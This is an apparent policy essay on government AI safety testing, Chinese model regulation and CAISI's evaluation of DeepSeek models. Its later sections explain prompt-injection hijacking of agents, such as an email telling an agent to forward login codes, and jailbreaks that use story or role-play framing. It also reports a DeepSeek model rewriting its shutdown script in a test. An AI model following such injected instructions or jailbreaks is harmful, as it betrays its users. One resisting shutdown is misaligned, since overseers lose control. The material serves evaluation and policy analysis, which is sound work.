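Publishing usually has drawbacks, however. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied cases where, for instance, a test is expensive or rivals learn from the result. Suppose these drawbacks amount to a loss of 15 points for each developer that publishes. The developer with 50 still publishes, since it is left with 35 and would get only 30 by staying silent with the two below it. The developer with 30 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 15, while customers value the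 last two silent developers at 20 each. If the loss rises to 25 points, the developer with 50 stays silent too, so silence no longer proves that a developer's score is terrible.

Ronald Dye (1985) considered buyers who do not know whether the seller has any information to disclose. Imagine ten developers, two with each of the five scores, where only one of each pair has taken a test. Publishing is free again, but customers cannot tell an untested developer from one that is hiding a result. The tested developers with 90, 70 and 50 publish, while those with 30 and 10 stay silent, as do the five untested ones. These seven silent developers average about 41, so the two with poor results look better than they should, and the untested developer that would have scored 90 looks much worse.

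Dye's version is the closest to government testing of AI. NIST does not say which models CAISI tested before release, so a customer who finds no result for a model cannot tell whether there is a bad result that was not published. A developer that expects to do badly also has a reason to avoid the test, because it can then truthfully say that it is not hiding a result. The version with costs is also relevant, because after the June order a developer with a fairly safe model could reasonably decide that dealing with the government was too risky. The lack of an agreement is therefore poor evidence that a company's models are dangerous.

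There is some evidence that developers lose little by not publishing safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and just nine had results available by launch day. For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure. These figures cover safety tests of any kind, and the companies may have run others privately. But if customers had strongly favoured models with published results, many more of these models would have come with them. People choosing a model may care more about its price and abilities, or may not know how to compare one company's safety tests with another's.

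### Secrecy about the results

Customers cannot judge a developer for not reporting test results if they never see other developers' results, and the US government has become more secretive about its tests. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration implemented the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

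The August framework has stayed secret despite a lawsuit. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities to choose a model and find its weak safeguards. Publishing the test questions could let developers train on them, deliberately or by accident, and make the next results meaningless. Developers also have trade secrets to protect and might submit fewer models if they expected the government to publish everything it found. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House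 asking it to let CAISI resume publishing. He accepted that powerful models raise real security problems and asked for publication only "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

These reasons for secrecy apply much less to basic facts about the programme. A list of tested models, with the date of each test and whether the developer made changes, would be of almost no use to an attacker but would let customers see which developers submit their models regularly. A developer could object that the list would draw attention to any model it had withheld, but that attention is how unravelling is supposed to press developers to take part. The present secrecy makes it safer to submit a model, because a bad result stays private, but it also makes it easier to withhold one.

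CAISI continued to publish some reports after the reported halt. NIST lists three assessments of particular models from that period, all of Chinese models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.2 report came out on 17 July, about five weeks after the Wall Street Journal's story. Officials may have lifted the pause by then, or they may never have meant it to cover foreign models. CAISI's public reports had already concentrated on Chinese models before the halt. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and 2026, while the last public reports devoted to American models were the joint tests with Britain in late 2024.

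The newer reports do include American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI tested versions of these with the developers' external safeguards turned off. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have given CAISI special access, though this could have been before or after release. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but does not name them in its text.

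Customers can therefore read CAISI's assessments of several Chinese models but cannot use its reports to choose between American developers. Anthropic has given government testers early access and Meta has no known agreement, but CAISI has not recently published a report devoted to a model from either company. Officials can still press Meta to take part, as they did in June, but CAISI's publications give Meta's customers no reason to do so.

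### Lessons from voluntary pollution programmes

Voluntary programmes have a longer history in pollution control. Since the late 1980s, federal law has required many American factories to report their toxic chemical releases each year, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers have used these figures to check whether companies that joined a voluntary programme did better than those that stayed out.

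The American chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care program in 1989, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice in areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the program's first decade, members largely judged their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling behind.

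*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than the rest and may have improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, after allowing for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not.

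In 1991 a regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), began inviting companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals through its 33/50 programme. It wanted total releases to fall from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies could set their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them, but the EPA publicly recognised those that took part. About 1,300 companies joined, and total releases reached the 50% target a year early.

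It is less clear how much of the reduction was due to the programme. The EPA measured progress from 1988, so its total included cuts that companies had made before the first invitation. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) found that taking part led chemical companies to cut their releases significantly more. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals, which companies had to phase out under other rules, and found no reduction due to the programme in most industries. A programme can therefore report an impressive total even if it changed little, and the same caution applies to CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations.

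The two programmes also show why a list of members can mislead. Heavy polluters had good reasons to join, since they faced the most criticism and had the most to gain from looking responsible. Developers of the most capable AI models are in a similar position because officials worry about them most. Their early agreements with CAISI may reflect this attention more than the safety of their models.

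Government testing of AI has one important advantage over both pollution programmes. CAISI and UK AISI examine the product themselves, so they can find problems the company does not know about, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. But AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. To learn whether participation makes models safer, researchers would need comparable results for developers inside and outside the programme. CAISI could produce some of these results by running the same tests on every leading model once it is public, and publishing the scores for American models alongside the Chinese ones.

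## What Chinese developers submit to their own government and to outsiders

No Chinese developer has a known agreement with CAISI or UK AISI, but a company must test a chatbot and file it with the Chinese government before opening it to the public in mainland China. American and British law does not require this. The tests mostly concern political speech and other sensitive content, so they reveal little about hacking or weapons. They also apply to services offered to the public, while foreign testers have mostly examined Chinese models by downloading the weights.

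### Filing a chatbot with the government

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 17 covers services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any general chatbot. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

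China's national committee for cybersecurity standards set the pass marks in February 2024 in a document called TC260-003, which lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm.

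When a company has built a new chatbot, its staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, at least 96% of which must be acceptable. They then write three sets of questions and test the chatbot on a random sample from each.

| Questions | Minimum in the set | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers (900 of 1,000) |
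| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused (285 of 300) |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused (15 of 300) |

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive subject. The model has to answer some questions about China's political system, history and culture, and its answers must be acceptable.

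The company sends its test questions, its results and the keywords it uses to block content to the CAC's local office. Officials then question the chatbot themselves. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024), an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. It passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months. Chinese officials can therefore delay a launch until a company changes its product, which CAISI and UK AISI cannot do.

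A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the 2024 document in November 2025 and kept its basic approach of question sets and pass rates. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get through filing.

### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

TC260-003 advises providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy or modify itself, and for misuse in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It sets no separate test or pass rate for any of these dangers.

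A company could add questions about weapons to its set, but the pass mark applies to the whole sample. If 20 of the 2,000 questions were about biological weapons, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that gave dangerous help on all ten could still score 99%. Even a perfect score would not show what the model is able to do, because the test measures how it answers with its safeguards on.

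Foreign testers have found weak safeguards against these dangers in Chinese models. The CAC's first chatbot approvals, in August 2023, included one for Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI. Three years later, the company's GLM-5.2 model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI and UK AISI found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, TechInformed reported. A chatbot can meet the filing standard without refusing such tasks, so neither result means that the company broke a Chinese rule.

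Some Chinese researchers do test for these dangers, outside the filing system. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of leading Chinese and foreign models that were already public. The tests covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. The laboratory concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines" for unacceptable risk, but it could not rule out that most had crossed a lower warning line in biology and chemistry.

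### Whether the rules cover weights

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China. A company that only uploaded model weights to a site such as Hugging Face would apparently have nothing to file. Most leading Chinese developers do run a chatbot, but their filings cover the service, including keyword lists and filters that a downloaded copy of the model lacks. Anyone who uses the weights to build a public chatbot in China becomes a provider with duties under the same rules.

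The Chinese government could still stop a release. It allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which suggests that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, as Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The releases do not show that officials tested the models first. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and making AI secure and controllable, and Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. The balance could shift as the models improve. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026), for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that China might decide the strongest models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

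China's commerce and science ministries moved towards controlling weights on 16 October 2026, when they proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. Most AI technology would stay free to export, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, but the rules would ban exports of large models trained on what the government classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quoted the account as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

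The wording suggests that officials regard publishing weights as a kind of export. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explained that the restrictions would not cover foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). The filing rules therefore cover services inside China, while the export rules would cover technology leaving the country. Registration is not a safety test, and there is no sign that it required anyone to test DeepSeek's or MiniMax's models for hacking or weapons abilities.

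### Promises and published results

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises that come closer to the concerns of CAISI and UK AISI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. Zhipu did not publish one by then. The commitments mentioned evaluations by companies' "home governments", so signing did not oblige Zhipu to let foreign officials test anything.

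In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. Their promises included setting up safety teams and having testers attack their models before release. They did not promise to hold back a model that reached a particular level of danger.

Outsiders can rarely check whether companies keep such promises, because few Chinese models come with published safety results. Results can also come late. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a detailed safety evaluation in *Nature* that September. It rated the model without filters as about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the filters used on DeepSeek's own service.

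The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. It acknowledged that the index rewards self-governance and disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because the state already regulates them. The grades are therefore stronger evidence of limited disclosure than of limited testing.

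### The delayed weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai went further than its earlier promises when it released GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find software vulnerabilities. It launched the model on its own servers on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in exploiting flaws. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights.

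The delay kept the weights private, but paying customers could already use the model. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed subscriptions from $18. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* described a separate programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The partners probably had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers, since a special programme would otherwise have had little purpose.

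While GLM-5.3 was still on hold, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which people had already been using under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. Z.ai does not appear to have announced a similar delay for Flash.

Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3's weights too, but it is hard to tell what the two-week delay achieved. The model card lists many coding and hacking scores, but no safety test results or changes made during the delay. Z.ai had described three layers of protection: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training can carry over to the published weights, and users can undo it.

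Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model, but it changed the licence for GLM-5.3. A company that sells access to models must now pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. This requirement gives Z.ai some control over how the largest cloud companies use the model, but it does not stop a criminal who runs the model privately.

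Z.ai did not name its partners, so it is also unclear whether any government was among them. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai said it had worked with "security teams in China" to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Those teams could have been companies, universities or state bodies, and may not have been the partners who tested the model during the delay.

### DeepSeek's policy for releasing weights

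On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which sets out a general procedure for decisions like this one. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) described the policy as the first in China written specifically for open-weight models. Approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model, without the filters on its servers, for hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

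In a shutdown experiment that Concordia AI had reported a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would turn it off. It did so in 40% of trials without the provider's filters, compared with 12% with them. Testing only the online service, which includes those filters, would have greatly understated the problem.

DeepSeek assigns each model a tier in each risk area by comparing it with models that other companies have already released.

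| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of how close the model is to a "red line", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red line, and approval by the committee |

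Because the scale is relative, a model's tier can fall even if the model stays the same. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and DeepSeek has a model that solves 70, which puts DeepSeek's model in L2. If Z.ai then publishes a model that solves 80, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. This has some logic, since attackers could use the stronger model instead. But if several companies followed the same policy, each release would make the next one easier to approve.

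DeepSeek's internal committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, law and product, and can invite outside experts, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek promises to explain in future model cards which risks it assessed and why it published the model, but it does not promise to release its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Neither Liu nor ChinaTechNews mentions any role for government testers. The policy is only days old, so nobody outside the company has seen DeepSeek hold back a model under it.

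### Early access for foreign governments

There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has given any foreign government a model before release. The closest known case is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI and UK AISI tested in July 2026. TechInformed's account indicates that they tested it before Moonshot published the weights, but does not mention any cooperation from the company. The testers ran only some of their evaluations because of how the model was hosted.

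When a developer hosts a model before releasing its weights, foreign testers have a chance to find dangers before anyone can download it, even without an agreement. Two weeks may not be enough. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights came out. An equally long assessment of GLM-5.3 would have ended about a week after Z.ai planned to release the weights.

A Chinese developer has little to gain from offering earlier access to CAISI, which assesses Chinese models as those of an adversary country. Z.ai has another reason for caution, because in January 2025 the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, put the company on its Entity List under the name Zhipu. The listing restricts American exports to Z.ai. It does not forbid CAISI to test Z.ai's models, but it could complicate sending technical findings back to the company. A developer that chose UK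 AISI as a more neutral tester could still expect the US government to learn the results, because UK AISI worked with CAISI on Kimi K3.

Chinese law also restricts what developers can share with foreign testers. Rules from 2021 forbid people to give unpublished software vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product, so a company whose model had found such flaws could not simply give them to CAISI as evidence of the model's abilities. Under the proposed export rules, sending a government the weights of an unreleased model would probably count as an export, though access through an API would not. A Chinese developer could therefore probably offer foreign testers private access to a model on its own servers more easily than a copy of the model, though the testers could not use that access for classified questions.

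## The 2025 US assessment of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a company with which it had no agreement. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by any government agency. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models were less capable than the best American ones, more expensive to use than one small American model, and much easier to turn to harmful purposes. Its evidence is stronger on security than on cost.

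### The mandate and the models

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that anyone could download and came close to the best American models on many tests. On 1 August, seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about DeepSeek (Office of Senator Young, 2025). They asked his department to look for backdoors in Chinese open models and to find out whether applications built on them were sending Americans' data to China. They also asked how he would use CAISI to investigate, and whether Chinese developers had obtained restricted chips or broken American models' terms of use.

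America's AI Action Plan, which the administration released in July, directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how closely they followed the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed further duties, including assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign AI, and possible security weaknesses.

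CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its May update, R1-0528, and V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, so the other six presumably covered security, safeguards and censorship.

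By the time CAISI published its assessment, people had been using R1 for eight months and V3.1 for about six weeks. DeepSeek had released an experimental successor, V3.2-Exp, the day before.

### Running the models without DeepSeek

Ticong reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) that CAISI ran the models' weights itself rather than using their developers' online services. That must be wrong for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, because their developers do not publish the weights. CAISI probably followed the procedure described in its 2026 report on GLM-5.2, for which it downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers, and used APIs to reach the OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also reproduced some of the scores that Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2, to check that it had set the model up properly.

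CAISI warned in 2026 that tests through a developer's API, where the developer's own filters may apply, could give different results from tests of the weights, especially for security and safeguards. Testing the weights also doesn't show what DeepSeek does with users' data. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused the DeepSeek app of sending data back to China. CAISI could not check that claim by running the model on its own machines.

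Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" versions of open models and so has an interest in the matter, wrote the harshest critique of the evaluation. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* accused NIST of deliberately blurring the distinction between running the weights at home, which sends nothing to DeepSeek, and using the app, which sends every question to servers in China. Hartford is right that these are different risks. But CAISI's results on hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship come from the weights, so they apply most directly to people who run the model themselves.

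### Performance

NIST announced that the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". CAISI republished many of the scores in December 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

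| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
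| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The "over 20%" figure is relative. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%. The difference is about 12 percentage points, which means Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1. On MMLU-Pro, the gap was barely one percentage point.

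The result also depends on which American model is used for comparison. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of these eight benchmarks. It beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison with published weights, on six, losing only on the two hacking tests. A company that wanted to run a model on its own machines could reasonably have concluded from CAISI's figures that DeepSeek's was more capable for most purposes.

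Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek on MMLU-Pro and GPQA were close to DeepSeek's own, but CAISI's score on SWE-bench Verified was much lower. They blamed a weak harness, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and try again. A model may fail a task with a poor harness but complete it with a good one, so they thought CAISI had underestimated DeepSeek's ability.

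CAISI's harness seems to have held back GPT-5 about as much as V3.1. DeepSeek had reported 66.0% for V3.1 and OpenAI 74.9% for GPT-5, so each model scored 11 or 12 points lower in CAISI's test. Opus 4 scored only about six points below Anthropic's figure of 72.5%. On the developers' own figures, the best American model solved about 13% more tasks than V3.1, compared with 22% more on CAISI's, so the criticism reduces the American lead in software engineering but does not eliminate it. In 2026 CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-bench Verified scores tended to be lower than other evaluators', and attributed this to differences in instructions, harness and computing budget.

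Solutions to some Cybench exercises are online, and NIST reported three cases in which GPT-5 found one instead of solving the exercise. NIST found no such cases for R1 or R1-0528. These cases may not come from the runs behind the published scores. If they do, they could have added at most 7.5 points to GPT-5's score, since Cybench has 40 exercises. Without those points, GPT-5 would still have led V3.1 by 26 points.

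### Cost

DeepSeek was known partly for its low prices, so CAISI's finding on cost was a surprise. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks.

CAISI compared the cost of completing a task, which can differ a lot from the advertised price. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. If a model priced at $1 per million tokens needs three million for a task, the task costs $3. A model priced at $2 per million that needs only one million tokens completes the same task for $2. According to Ticong, V3.1 lost much of its price advantage through retries and extra passes.

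Hartford complained that NIST had given no method for this finding, which he took to be about cost per token. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* described it as a comparison of whole tasks, and said CAISI had explained why it chose GPT-5-mini and acknowledged the limits of the pairing. CAISI explained the method more fully in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used the developers' listed prices and counted only tasks both models had solved, so that giving up early would not make a model look cheaper.

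A fairer objection is that no single American model led in both performance and cost. Customers had to choose between GPT-5, which led in performance, and GPT-5-mini, which led in cost. The finding also has little bearing on people who run DeepSeek's weights on their own hardware, since they pay for chips and electricity rather than tokens.

The cost comparison was also out of date almost at once. CAISI had found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than V3.1, but the day before the report came out, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp and cut its API prices by more than half. That would have made DeepSeek cheaper, provided the new model used a similar number of tokens. By May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

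### Agent hijacking

An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions, for instance by reading email, opening files or running programs. A user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's messages, one of which contains an attacker's hidden instructions to forward the user's login codes. If the agent follows those instructions, the attacker has hijacked it without breaking into the user's computer.

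CAISI had been testing for this since before it got its present name. According to NIST, its staff had earlier tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from researchers at ETH Zurich. The agent does an ordinary job in an office, travel service, messaging system or bank, with simulated tools for each, and the material it has to read contains an instruction from the attacker. The testers then check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

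In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, which NIST called DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details.

DeepSeek's rates were high in absolute terms, so the twelvefold difference was not just between a tiny risk and a small one. Ticong wrote that a DeepSeek model tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review reported that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model wrote none.

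This is probably CAISI's most useful finding for ordinary businesses. Hijacking an agent harms the person using it, so users have every reason to leave the agent's defences in place. Their ability to retrain an open-weight model therefore makes no difference, unless they retrain it to be more resistant. A business can also limit the damage itself, for example by requiring a person to approve every outgoing email.

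The weakness is not necessarily a permanent feature of Chinese or open-weight models. In 2026 CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a more demanding test. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, placed in emails, calendar entries and documents, and used whichever worked best on each model for each kind of attack. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models.

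### Jailbreaks and removable safeguards

In a jailbreak, a user who wants to cause harm tries to get around a model's refusals. For example, a model that refuses to write malicious software may agree if the user presents the request as part of a story or tells the model it is playing a character without rules. CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to a set of openly malicious requests. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

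Ticong gave slightly different figures of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. These may cover other models or particular kinds of request, but the gap is very large either way.

The choice of jailbreak could have affected the result. Developers train their models against techniques they know about, so a jailbreak may fail against GPT-5 only because OpenAI had already dealt with it. By 2026 CAISI was trying 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reporting the most effective, which is a fairer comparison. It had also started measuring how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a model can agree to help and then produce nothing useful. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The 94% figure for R1-0528 measures how often the model responded, so it doesn't establish that the answers would have worked.

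Hartford also argued that DeepSeek's weakness was typical of open models, and that CAISI hid this by leaving out others such as Llama and Mistral. He overlooked gpt-oss, an open model that CAISI included, though he separately described it as "hilariously easy to jailbreak". NIST did not list the models behind the American average of 8%, and its announcement gives no separate jailbreak score for gpt-oss. If gpt-oss was one of four models in that average, it can have responded to at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused them all. That would be far below DeepSeek's 94%. A test of several American and European open models would have settled whether the weakness was typical.

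CAISI's result does not necessarily contradict DeepSeek's own evaluation in *Nature*, which had compared R1 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was more than a year old, and CAISI compared DeepSeek with newer models.

Jailbreak scores are also less informative for open-weight models, because a user who has trained away the refusals in gpt-oss or R1 needs no jailbreak. CAISI acknowledged this in its GLM-5.2 report, describing its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

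The difference between 94% and 8% is therefore a poor measure of what a determined and capable attacker could do with DeepSeek's weights. It matters more for people who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model, and for companies that offer one to customers and do not want it to explain how to make malware. Such companies can also add their own protections. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei said blocked nearly all common threats, according to Ticong.

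Requests that are not overtly malicious are also a problem. GLM-5.2 refused most overtly malicious requests in CAISI's 2026 test, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits but did not mention a criminal purpose.

### Chinese Communist Party narratives

The Action Plan had asked specifically for tests of propaganda and censorship. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. It then measured how many Communist Party narratives, from a list it considered inaccurate or misleading, appeared in the answers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models.

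The underlying rates were fairly low. Ticong reported that V3.1 followed misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice that of the American models in English and at least four times as high in Chinese.

CAISI rated R1-0528 the most secure DeepSeek model, but later called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Before CAISI published, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had cited data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled version DeepSeek had released. The model often answered sensitive questions about China with stock phrases common in state media.

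CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so the bias must have come from the model's training and not from a filter in DeepSeek's app. Downloading the model therefore does not remove it. Retraining can help, but the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reported that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what the Chinese Communist Party calls "information guidance" (the steering of public opinion).

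Hartford objected that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. CAISI did ask the American models the same questions about China, which gives a fair comparison on that subject. It had no matching questions on, for example, American foreign policy, so the evaluation can't show that American models are neutral in general. Hartford also thought it was neither surprising nor a security problem that a Chinese model reflects Chinese views. He is probably right about security for most users, though a news organisation or a school might still want to know that the model reflects those views.

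### Downloads

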